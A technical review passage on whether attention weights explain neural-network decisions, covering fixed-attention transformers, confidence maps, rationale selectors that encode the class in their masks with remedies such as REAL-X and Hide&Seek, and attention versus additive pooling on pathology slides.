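Research on transformers, the networks behind current language models, supports the claim that a network can be accurate without informative attention weights. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every word, a head computes weights over the words of the text and passes on the weighted sum, a process called self-attention. Several groups have replaced these weights with fixed ones. A heatmap of fixed weights is the same for every text, so it cannot explain any particular answer.

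*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) trained transformers from the start with attention weights that were the same for every text. In one version the weights were random and never changed, and in another they were adjusted during training. The table gives results for English-to-German translation, where a higher BLEU score means closer agreement with human translations, and for predicting the next word, where lower perplexity is better.

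| Self-attention | Parameters, translation | BLEU | Parameters, next word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67 million | 27.67 | 70 million | 38.21 |
| Fixed, learned | 67 million | 27.27 | 58 million | 40.60 |
| Fixed, random | 61 million | 23.89 | 53 million | 50.52 |

Tay and colleagues had not expected the fixed versions to work at all. Learned fixed weights lowered the BLEU score by only 0.4 points and raised perplexity by 6%, while random ones lowered the score by almost 4 points and raised perplexity by 32%. None of these networks was larger than the ordinary transformer, so they didn't need extra parameters to work without weights that depend on the text.

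The loss was much greater on tasks that compare two sentences. Fixed learned weights lowered the score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 83.5 to 75.1. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.2% to 91.2%, but accuracy on deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. The network receives both sentences as one text, so it needs self-attention to match words between them. In most cases, Tay and colleagues also could not replace cross-attention, which connects a translation to its source sentence. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) cites two further translation studies from 2020. Raganato and colleagues used fixed patterns for all but one head in each encoder layer without losing quality. You and colleagues used fixed bell curves with little loss of quality but found cross-attention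 harder to replace.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making attention random. In Frozen-QK, the parameters that compute the attention weights are random and never change during training, but the weights still depend on the text. In MixiT, the weights themselves are random and the same for every text.

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
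|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Looking up a value in a list of pairs, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

MixiT did better than the ordinary transformer at judging whether a review is positive, but it almost completely failed to look up values in lists, because the right place to look differs in every list. Much of the earlier dispute over attention concerned reviews, where a network evidently needs little help from its attention weights. Frozen-QK's good results also show that the attention parameters can stay untrained as long as the weights vary with the text and the other layers can adapt to them.

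In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) gave every version of their language model the same number of parameters, about 500 million. Models that used the same attention weights for every text kept over 92% of the ordinary model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks. The loss is larger than it sounds, because random guessing already scores about 40% on these tasks. If the ordinary model scored 50%, for example, a model with 92% of its accuracy would score 46%, losing four of the ten points above guessing. Models that passed no information between words scored close to chance. Xue and colleagues also found that some simplified forms of attention failed when used in every layer but worked well when every second layer kept ordinary attention, so other layers can make up for weak ones.

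### Removing attention from finished networks

All these networks were trained with unusual attention from the start, so they don't show whether an ordinary network ignores its attention weights. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) instead examined the already trained language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many texts, then trained a small classifier on top of the otherwise unchanged model.

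Scores fell by 8% on average over six tasks. Replacing the half of the heads judged least dependent on the text usually made little difference. Hassid and colleagues conclude that the models depend on attention less than people thought, and suggest that explanations based on attention weights "might not be crucial for models' success".

The average hides large differences between tasks. Hassid and colleagues also tested RoBERTa with each word attending only to itself, which gives a floor for comparison because no information passes between words. The last column below divides the loss from averaging by the gap between ordinary attention and this floor.

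| Task | Ordinary | Averaged | No exchange | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 37% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Does one sentence follow from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 8% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% |

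The shares are rough because the scores are rounded, especially for MRPC, where the gap is small. Still, averaging hurt performance most on the two tasks that compare sentences, as in the experiments of Tay and colleagues. For names and parts of speech, a fixed pattern that combines neighbouring words is nearly enough. Averaging also did more damage when the models had to fill in masked words, their original training task. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity rose from about 2 to between 3 and 3.5.

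These results show that the third step of the argument does not hold in general. A transformer can learn to translate text or classify reviews with fixed attention, but one trained with ordinary attention often does worse when its attention weights can no longer vary. The text classifiers trained with equal weights showed the same contrast.

Hassid and colleagues also found that models with better scores lost more from averaging. Across the six tasks, the 12-layer version of RoBERTa lost an average of about 9% of its score, and the 24-layer version about 12%. If larger networks tended to ignore their attention weights, the larger model should have lost less. The comparison isn't clean, because the larger model also has more heads to replace, and small disturbances can add up over more layers.

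More recent results seem to show the opposite. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of a language model's attention heads with their average patterns halfway through training, then kept training the other parameters. Perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. But the larger model also processed texts twice as long, and in the smaller models, longer texts alone made the rise smaller. Neither study therefore settles whether size makes attention weights less important.

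Li and colleagues chose the heads whose weights varied least from text to text. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the loss in performance. So within one network, the weights of some heads depend mainly on word position, while those of others depend on what the text says. There may be no single answer to whether a network with hundreds of heads uses its attention.

### Giving the classifier only the weighted features

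Another approach is to design the network so that it can't bypass its attention weights. *Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) did this for image classification. An ordinary convolutional classifier condenses the picture into one list of numbers, the global features $g$, and a last layer chooses the class from them. Jetley and colleagues removed this direct route from $g$ to the class. Their network scores each location, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and chooses the class using only the weighted sum of the local features $\ell_i$.

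Adding attention at two layers of the network reduced the error from 30.6% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the error fell from 34.6% to 26.8%. Attention slightly increased the error in a residual network, where features can skip layers. The maps also outlined objects well. For cars, the overlap between the highlighted area and the true outline was 61%, compared with 20% for an earlier method based on the network's activations.

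The overlap with cars is evidence that the weights are plausible, and the lower error shows that the new design helps, but neither establishes that the weights are faithful. Jetley and colleagues write that the network is "forced to learn a pattern of attention", but equal weights would also satisfy their constraint, since the weighted sum would then be a plain average. They don't scale the local features to unit length, so the features' lengths could compensate for the weights. They also use attention late in the network, where the features at each location already mix information from a large part of the picture.

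One detail of their design weakens the distinction between attention and confidence. In their more accurate version, the score of location $i$ is

$$c_i = \langle u,\ \ell_i + g\rangle = \langle u, \ell_i\rangle + \langle u, g\rangle$$

where $u$ is a learned list of numbers and the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The last term is the same for every location, so it cancels when the scores become weights. As written, the score therefore depends only on the local features, and computing it takes a single filter. That is how a confidence channel works, except that here the values compete for a total of one and multiply features instead of finished predictions. An attention module can thus be as small as a confidence channel, and nothing about attention in itself requires three times the parameters.

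As in the text classifiers, a linear last layer makes each location's contribution easy to calculate. Location $i$ adds $a_i\,\langle w, \ell_i\rangle$ to the score of a class, where $w$ holds the layer's parameters for that class. A heatmap of these products would account for any change in feature length that compensates for $a_i$.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Rizzo and colleagues compared two designs that differ in several ways at once, and any of these differences could explain their results.

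| | Spatial attention | Spatial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | about three times as many | fewer |
| Source of the weights | separate module | extra channel of the main layers |
| Layers used only for the weights | three | none |
| Last function | sigmoid | not stated |

It is also unclear whether both kinds of weights multiply the same features. FC4's confidence weights multiply finished colour estimates, and the paper doesn't say how many channels the confidence map multiplies in the video networks. If the features differ in number or size, the LSTM that receives them may also differ.

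The most important step would be to vary the number of parameters independently of where the weights come from. This requires four networks, and Rizzo and colleagues trained two of them.

| | Fewer parameters | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Extra channel | the confidence network of 2022 | extra layers in the main path, with confidence as a channel of the last one |
| Separate module | a module with a single filter | the attention network of 2022 |

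All four networks should use the same last function and multiply the same features. If both large networks depended less on their weights than both small ones, that would support the parameter argument. If both networks with a separate module depended less on their weights, the separation would be the more likely cause. Rizzo and colleagues also suggest this cause when they point out that confidence is learned together with the other feature maps. Testing modules of several widths would show whether any effect of size is gradual. Hu and colleagues noted that a separate branch could compute FC4's confidence, so the same comparison is possible with single photographs.

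Another set of networks should keep the saliency module small and enlarge the LSTM instead. This is closer to what Rizzo and colleagues have in mind, because the added parameters could help solve the task regardless of what the mask contains.

An experimenter could test for compensation by comparing three versions of the network, in which the weights multiply raw features, features of unit length, or finished colour estimates. If FC4's protection matters, the heatmap should rank locations most accurately in the third version, provided that the network only sums the weighted estimates afterwards. The experimenter could measure this accuracy by removing the high-weight and low-weight locations separately.

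After training, the experimenter should shuffle the learned weights or replace them with the network's average mask, rather than random numbers, and measure how much both the output and the error change. Since the video task apparently doesn't need saliency, the experiment should include a second task where retraining with constant weights clearly increases the error. Otherwise, a network of any size may ignore its weights because they were never useful.

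Rizzo and colleagues needed about 24 hours to train one network. At that rate, training four networks from five random starting points each, on all four splits of the data, would take 80 days on a single graphics processor, or less than two weeks on six.

No published study appears to have made this comparison between attention and confidence. Xue and colleagues use a similar method, holding the number of parameters fixed while changing how attention works, but they measure accuracy and the shape of the attention patterns, not faithfulness. Tay and colleagues combined fixed and ordinary attention, which added about 10 million parameters and raised the GLUE score from 83.5 to 84.1. As a control for size, they tested an ordinary transformer with the same number of extra parameters. It scored 82.8, so size alone did not explain the gain.

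## Masks that carry the answer themselves

Rizzo and colleagues suggested that confidence maps did better than attention partly because the network learns them together with its other feature maps. But joint training can also make a mask misleading. This is clearest in networks that select a few parts of the input and predict from those parts alone, because training can make the choice of parts encode the answer.

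### Selecting first and predicting second

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for text. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word a 1 or a 0. A second network, the predictor, receives only the words with a 1 and predicts the class from them. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

$$L = \text{prediction error from } (m \odot x) \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{number of words kept})$$

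where $x$ is the text, $m$ is the mask of ones and zeros, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each word. A further penalty favours unbroken phrases. On beer reviews, 80 to 96% of the selected text came from sentences about the aspect in question, such as the beer's smell. An attention network did worse on this measure.

Later designs select features of any kind, such as pixels or laboratory values. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which keeps the same number of features for every input. INVASE, by Yoon and colleagues, penalizes each feature it selects, so the number can vary between inputs. Both hide the remaining features from the predictor, usually by setting them to zero.

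The predictor can't use a word that it never receives, and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites this guarantee of faithfulness as a reason the design is important in language research. But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can itself convey information to the predictor.

### How a selection becomes a code

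Suppose that the task is to sort hotel reviews into positive and negative ones. The table compares an informative mask with a coded one.

| Review | Class | Informative mask keeps | Coded mask keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was clean and quiet. | positive | "clean", "quiet" | "The" |
| The room was not clean. | negative | "not", "clean" | "." |
| The pool was closed but we loved it. | positive | "loved" | "The" |

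With the coded masks, the selector classifies the full review, then keeps the first word, "The", if it predicts positive and the full stop if it predicts negative. The predictor only has to map "The" to positive and the full stop to negative. It is right whenever the selector is right, even though neither token has anything to do with the hotel.

Training doesn't discourage this code and somewhat favors it. The informative masks keep five words in total, for a penalty of $5\lambda$, while the coded masks keep three, for a penalty of $3\lambda$. The code also makes the prediction task easier, because the predictor doesn't have to learn what "not clean" means.

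A coded mask would pass Rizzo and colleagues' first test, which replaced the learned weights with random ones. If the mask kept random words, the predictor would lose the code and its accuracy would drop to about chance. The prediction depends entirely on the mask, but the highlighted words are not the reason for the decision. To expose the code, an experimenter could change "clean" to "dirty" in the first review and run both networks again. The prediction would change, even though the mask had marked "clean" as irrelevant.

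### Codes in trained networks

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a similar first-word and last-word code as a thought experiment and call the problem degeneration. They then looked for it in networks that judge a beer's appearance from short reviews. In one version, the selector also received the class that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text, so it had an answer to encode. To measure how much predictive information the selectors left out, they trained another network on the unselected words. The table gives the accuracy obtained from each part of the text.

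| Selector | From the selected words (%) | From the unselected words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Also given the predicted class | 87.0 | 85.8 |

The last selector left out more of the evidence than a random one did, but its predictor reached 87.1% accuracy, the same as a classifier that read the full text. The most likely explanation is that the selector encoded the class in its choice of words. On longer reviews, giving the selector the predicted class raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, while the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

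Their evidence for a code in the original design is weaker. In another experiment, its selector often kept colour words, which they interpreted as a code that assigns some colours to each class. But drinkers may prefer some colours, in which case the words are ordinary evidence. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a clearer example. Its selector degenerated in most cases without any special design, keeping the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the second class.

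Liu and colleagues argue that even a random selector can mislead the predictor. Their selector kept a tenth of each beer review without regard to the class. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, whereas a network trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the selection had created links between meaningless words and classes. However, the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training data rather than learned a useful code, which would have to work on new inputs.

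### Why joint training favours a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that encoding the class in the choice of features can be the best solution to the training problem. Suppose the input has $D$ features and determines the class with certainty, and there are $K \le D$ classes. If the training objective penalizes each additional feature, the best jointly trained selector and predictor keep at most one feature per input.

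The proof constructs the code by assigning each class its own feature, regardless of what that feature measures. The selector identifies the class and keeps only its assigned feature, and the predictor infers the class from which feature was kept. The predictor makes no errors and the selector keeps at most one feature, so any mask that keeps more is worse. If the input leaves the class uncertain, each combination of kept features can stand for a different set of class probabilities.

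The theorem concerns perfect training, which real networks may not reach. But Jethani and colleagues found that L2X came close to it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. L2X identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy while keeping one pixel out of 784.

EVAL-X is a method for detecting masks that encode the class. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether each feature stays visible. These random masks contain no information about the class, so the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. The experimenter then gives it the selector's masked inputs and measures its accuracy. REAL-X, a selector proposed alongside EVAL-X, is trained with a predictor of this kind. BASE-X, a version that trains the selector and predictor jointly, is used for comparison.

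| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with the evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The evaluator's 11.4% accuracy on the L2X masks is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The figure is confounded, because the evaluator trained on random masks that keep about 392 pixels and would almost never have seen an image with only one. Still, a single pixel can't identify a digit 96% of the time unless its position encodes the digit.

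The same contrast appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X had an accuracy of 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with the evaluator, which is close to chance because the dataset was split almost evenly between two classes. Two radiologists ranked the masks for 50 X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first, with an average rank of 1.08 against 3.57 for L2X. The ranking measures plausibility, but here it agrees with the evaluator's results.

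A mask can also show useful features while omitting an important one. In one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the sign of an eleventh feature determines whether the answer depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. A selector that keeps the right group reveals the sign through that choice, so it can omit the eleventh feature even though that feature matters for every input. Across three such tasks, L2X kept it in 24 to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47%, while REAL-X always kept it. Jethani and colleagues give a medical parallel in which a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The mask could show the scan and omit the blood test.

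Training a fresh network on the masked inputs does not solve the problem, because the new network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains in this way. The same concern applies to the masks that Rizzo and colleagues imposed on a simpler network.

EVAL-X can expose a private code, such as "The" standing for positive, but it can't show whether a word like "wonderful" influenced the original decision or was added to the mask afterwards to match it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that needs only the predicted class to construct an explanation of a film review, apparently by keeping words typical of that class. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, and the test did not flag the masks as a code.

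### Codes in ordinary attention

Attention weights usually vary smoothly instead of switching words on or off, but they can also encode the answer. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) set up a film-review classifier whose attention module computed its weights from the full review but could assign them only to the first five words and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". These tokens were the same in every review, so they contained no information about any particular one.

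In positive reviews, "A" received 68.0% of the attention. In negative reviews it received almost none, while "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4%. The network had no recurrent layer after attention and only summed the weighted word vectors. This sum discards word order, but it still differs between positive and negative reviews because the four tokens have different vectors. It lies near the vector for "A" in positive reviews and near the other three in negative reviews. Bai and colleagues suggest that "A" came to mark positive reviews during training because its vector is slightly closer to that of "good" than to that of "bad".

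The set-up is artificial because it withheld most of the useful words from the attention module, and the figures come from the training reviews. The experiment therefore shows that attention can learn a code, but not how often it does in normal use.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to prevent the predictor from learning the selector's code, which REAL-X does by training the predictor only on random masks. The drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible combination of visible features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features in the synthetic tasks. In the first task, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

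Bai and colleagues tested a similar remedy, which trains the predictor on random masks, freezes it, and only then trains the selector. Their alternative keeps joint training but multiplies the loss on each example by

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the class and $m$ the mask. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that 95% of the reviews in which the mask keeps "The" are positive. Each of those positive reviews then has a weight of about 0.53, and each negative exception has a weight of 10. The two classes count equally after weighting, so the predictor gains nothing by treating "The" as a sign of a positive review.

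They applied both remedies to a version of L2X whose selector also received the answer of the network it was explaining. The table shows how often that network gave its original answer when it received only the selected parts.

| Version of L2X | IMDB (%) | Yelp (%) | MNIST, 3 or 8 (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 |
| Selector also given the answer | 48.8 | 77.8 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
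| Same, predictor trained on random masks | 97.1 | 99.0 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| Same, examples reweighted | 94.3 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |

Random masks worked best on text and failed on digits. Bai and colleagues suggest that a few random words often reveal whether a review is positive, but a few random pixels give little information about a digit, so a predictor trained on such pixels learns slowly.

The remedy of Yu, Chang and colleagues keeps the selector and predictor together but adds a third network, which tries to predict the class from the unselected words. The selector incurs a penalty unless the third network does clearly worse than the predictor. Keeping only "The" would then incur a penalty, because the third network could still use "clean and quiet". For the selector that received the predicted class, adding the third network reduced accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%,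 while the predictor lost only 1.7 points. But 73.6% is still far above chance for two classes, so much of the evidence remained outside the mask.

Liu and colleagues instead train an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a negative review, the attacker can select the full stop from a positive review. The predictor then learns to give both classes equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. This improved the match with human annotations in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points out of 100. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise.

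The most recent remedy, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), replaces each unselected feature with a value drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the data. The hotel review is then always complete, with random words in place of the hidden ones, so the predictor can't easily detect which words the selector kept. In the synthetic tasks, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both found the deciding feature in a median of 100% of cases, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Hide&Seek also trained and ran in about 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

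Their proof that no code is possible assumes that the random values fit the visible ones. In practice they draw each value independently, which can create combinations that never occur in real data, and a predictor might learn to recognise these. They found no such leak in synthetic data, even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. A leak could be harder to avoid in photographs, because independently drawn pixels look like noise. Their image experiment compares which parts of a digit each method highlights, but doesn't test for a code. The remedy can also miss relevant features. On strongly correlated credit-card data, their network found 67% of the relevant features in one task without a deciding feature, while INVASE found all of them.

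### Limiting the weights

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Bounded logit attention*, restrict the form of the weights. Their module scores each location of a photograph with a single filter, sets every positive score to zero, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$\ell_i = \min(u \cdot f_i,\ 0), \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(\theta\,\ell_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\theta\,\ell_k)}$$

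Here $f_i$ holds the features at location $i$, $u$ is the filter, and $\theta$ is a fixed number that sets how sharply the weights differ. All locations with a score of zero share the highest weight. After training, the network keeps only these locations and averages their features with equal weight. Unlike L2X, it can keep a large area in one picture and a small one in another.

The version with bounded attention was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary classifier and 77.3% for L2X on the same features. In a separate comparison of maps, 62 volunteers preferred those from a slightly modified version to Grad-CAM maps in 71% of comparisons and preferred Grad-CAM in 14%.

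Baumhauer and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction, but they report no test of whether the masks encode the answer. The bound removes differences in weight among the kept locations, but the choice of which locations to keep can still carry information. With 49 locations, there are about 560 trillion possible selections.

In another experiment, they froze the image features and a classifier that had been trained without attention, then trained only the attention module. Accuracy on the dog breeds was 82.7%, the same as when the classifier and module were trained together. A frozen classifier can't learn a private code, so the network evidently didn't need one to be accurate. The module could still favour locations that push the classifier towards a particular breed, much as a selector can pick stock words for a class.

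The bound also failed when Baumhauer and colleagues added a summary of the whole picture to each location, as Jetley and colleagues had done. The scores fell to around −1,000, and the module kept only one location. Baumhauer and colleagues suspect that the summary allowed the module to "cheat" by being very certain of its choice. In the formula, the summary adds the same amount to every score, so a large negative amount may have pushed them all below zero, where the bound has no effect.

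### Could a confidence map carry a code?

None of these experiments used a confidence map, so we can judge FC4 only from its design. FC4 has no later layers that could decode a message in the confidences. Its output is a weighted sum of local colour estimates, and in the simplified case with two colour channels it always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. The hotel code would fail here because keeping a patch contributes only that patch's own estimate.

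The confidences can still encode the answer if the local estimates differ from one another. Suppose that one kind of patch always gives an estimate of 30 degrees and another always gives 60, whatever the light. Confidences of 2 and 1 then produce an answer of about 40 degrees, and confidences of 1 and 2 produce about 50. If the confidences depend on the light, they can move the answer to the right value even though the local estimates contain no information about it. Replacing them with random confidences would make the answer much worse, so the confidence map would appear faithful.

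FC4's training does little to encourage such a code. The selectors above reduce their penalty by keeping fewer features, but FC4 has no penalty for giving confidence to many patches. FC4 also computes each patch's local estimate and confidence from the same 64 channels, so if those channels contain enough information about the light to set the confidence, the network could use it to put the colour directly into the estimate. A partial code, in which confidences correct typical errors in the estimates, seems more likely than a complete one.

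The width of the patches matters too. Neighbouring outputs in FC4 share 30 of the 36 grid cells that each one draws on, so a bright spot on the heatmap may depend on a face some distance away. If every patch covered the whole photograph, each could estimate the light from all the evidence, and the estimates might become nearly identical. The confidences would then have little effect on the final result.

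The confidence map in the video networks of Rizzo and colleagues could more easily encode the answer, because the layers after the map trained together with it and could have learned to read the colour of the light from its values. The large errors under random confidences are consistent with both an encoded answer and a faithful map. Jethani and colleagues warn of a related problem in networks that compute separate linear weights for each input, since those weights can also encode the answer.

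An experimenter could separate the two by adapting the idea behind REAL-X. They would first train the video network with confidence maps shuffled between videos, so that the maps contain no information about the current light. They would then freeze everything except the confidence channel and train that channel alone. If the new maps clearly reduced the error, they would do so without a private code, because the frozen layers could not have learned one.

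## Attention and patch scores on tissue slides

A scanned slide of tissue can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts it into hundreds or tens of thousands of small patches before a network processes it. Each slide usually has one label, such as "cancer", and nobody has marked the patches that justify it. Learning from data of this kind is called multiple instance learning. The slide is a bag, and its patches are the instances. In the standard version of the problem, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is:

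$$Y = \max_k y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ contains cancer and 0 if it doesn't. The values of $y_k$ remain unknown during training.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed attention for this problem. They wanted doctors to receive the regions of interest along with the diagnosis, and described the attention weights as a proxy for scores of individual patches. Later papers often claim more. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) presents attention heatmaps as showing the regions that "most influenced the final prediction". *FOCUS* (2026) uses such heatmaps to locate diagnostic evidence in tissue from the brain and nervous system.

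### Three ways to combine the patches

An encoder, often trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each patch into a list of features $h_k$. In the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, a small module with parameters $w$ and $V$ computes the weights, and later layers $g$ make the prediction from the weighted sum:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}, \qquad \hat y = g\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big)$$

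The encoder processes each patch alone, so $h_k$ contains no information from the rest of the slide. This basic design avoids the mixing of information across inputs that made attention hard to interpret in recurrent text classifiers.

Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, apply the later layers to each patch separately and add up the results:

$$\hat y = \sum_k g(a_k h_k)$$

For each patch, $g(a_k h_k)$ gives one number per class. A positive number raises the score of that class, and a negative number lowers it.

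Conjunctive pooling comes from Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*. Their bag is a recording, such as an electrocardiogram, and its instances are the $t$ time points:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j\, g(h_j)$$

The attention module still has its own parameters, but its weights multiply finished local predictions, as the confidences in FC4 do. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights need not add up to 1.

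| Design | Source of the weights | What the weights multiply | What the heatmap usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | separate module | features | weights |
| Additive pooling | separate module | features, before each local prediction | local contributions |
| Conjunctive pooling | separate module | local predictions | weights times local predictions |
| FC4 | extra channel | local predictions | weights |

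### High attention on evidence against the diagnosis

A patch can have the highest attention weight on a slide and still count against the predicted class. In a network with attention pooling and a linear last layer, each patch adds $a_k s_k$ to the slide's score for cancer, where $a_k$ is the patch's attention weight and $s_k$ is the last layer's score for its features. If $s_k$ is negative, the patch lowers the cancer score even when its attention weight is the highest on the slide.

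| Patch | Attention $a_k$ | Score $s_k$ | Contribution | Probability of cancer without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tissue that resembles cancer | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 0.98 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 6 | +1.8 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary tissue | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.73 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, so the network predicts cancer. The heatmap is brightest on the benign patch, although that patch counts against the prediction. Removing it raises the probability to 0.98, because the remaining weights grow to add up to one again.

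Javed and colleagues give this kind of benign lookalike as a reason not to read attention as evidence for a diagnosis. The network may need to attend to such tissue to rule it out, but a doctor would see only a bright region. Attention weights also don't distinguish between classes, so on a slide with two subtypes of cancer the heatmap can highlight both without showing which region supports which subtype. Conversely, *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to the prediction.

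In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) describe a network that wrongly predicted from a slide of a head and neck tumour that the patient had no HPV infection. A heatmap with positive and negative values showed evidence for the infection at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist then found a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, at the border, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV in these tumours. The attention heatmap neither separated the two areas nor explained the negative prediction. Hense and colleagues chose this slide as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often attention misleads in this way.

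### What additive scores change

Javed and colleagues tested whether additive pooling reduces accuracy on three collections of slides. The tasks were to find breast cancer that had spread (Camelyon16) and to identify subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. They also made an additive version of TransMIL, a transformer in which patches exchange information before the network pools them. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the switch to additive pooling.

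| Network | Camelyon16 | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 77.3 → 83.0 | 88.3 → 88.6 | 87.8 → 91.5 |
| TransMIL | 80.5 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 89.5 | 91.5 → 91.1 |

The largest gain is about seven of the 129 test slides in Camelyon16, and the paper reports no error bars. The additive versions may not be more accurate, but they show no clear loss of accuracy on these tasks.

A pathologist outlined all the cancer in the Camelyon16 test slides. Javed and colleagues compared these outlines with two heatmaps from one additive network, one drawn from its attention weights and the other from its contributions. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, was 0.42 for the contributions and 0.36 for attention. Because both maps came from the same network, differences in network accuracy cannot explain the gap.

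This result is stronger than it looks, because a random map would score only about the share of patches that contain cancer, and in Camelyon16 the cancer often covers less than 1% of a slide. The attention weights had therefore found much of the tumour without any labelled patches. But agreement with a pathologist's outline is evidence that the map is plausible, not that it is faithful to how the network made its decision.

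Their evidence for faithfulness is mostly the formula, which defines the network's output as the sum of the contributions. When they plot that sum against the output, they necessarily get a straight line. For attention, they plot the median weight among the top 10% of patches against the output and find no relationship. There was little reason to expect one, since attention weights have no sign and aren't specific to any class.

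They also prove that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over every order in which the patches could be added. The result requires each patch's contribution to stay the same when other patches are absent, so the attention weights must stay fixed. In the example above, the benign patch contributes −1.0, but removing it and recomputing the weights raises the score by 2.9. In the additive TransMIL, a patch's features also include information from other patches. The contributions still add up exactly, but a patch's contribution may not come from the tissue at that location.

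The contributions were still useful for finding errors. In one case, the network called a benign slide malignant. The attention heatmap did not show why, but the additive heatmap highlighted germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes. The same pattern appeared in several other false positives.

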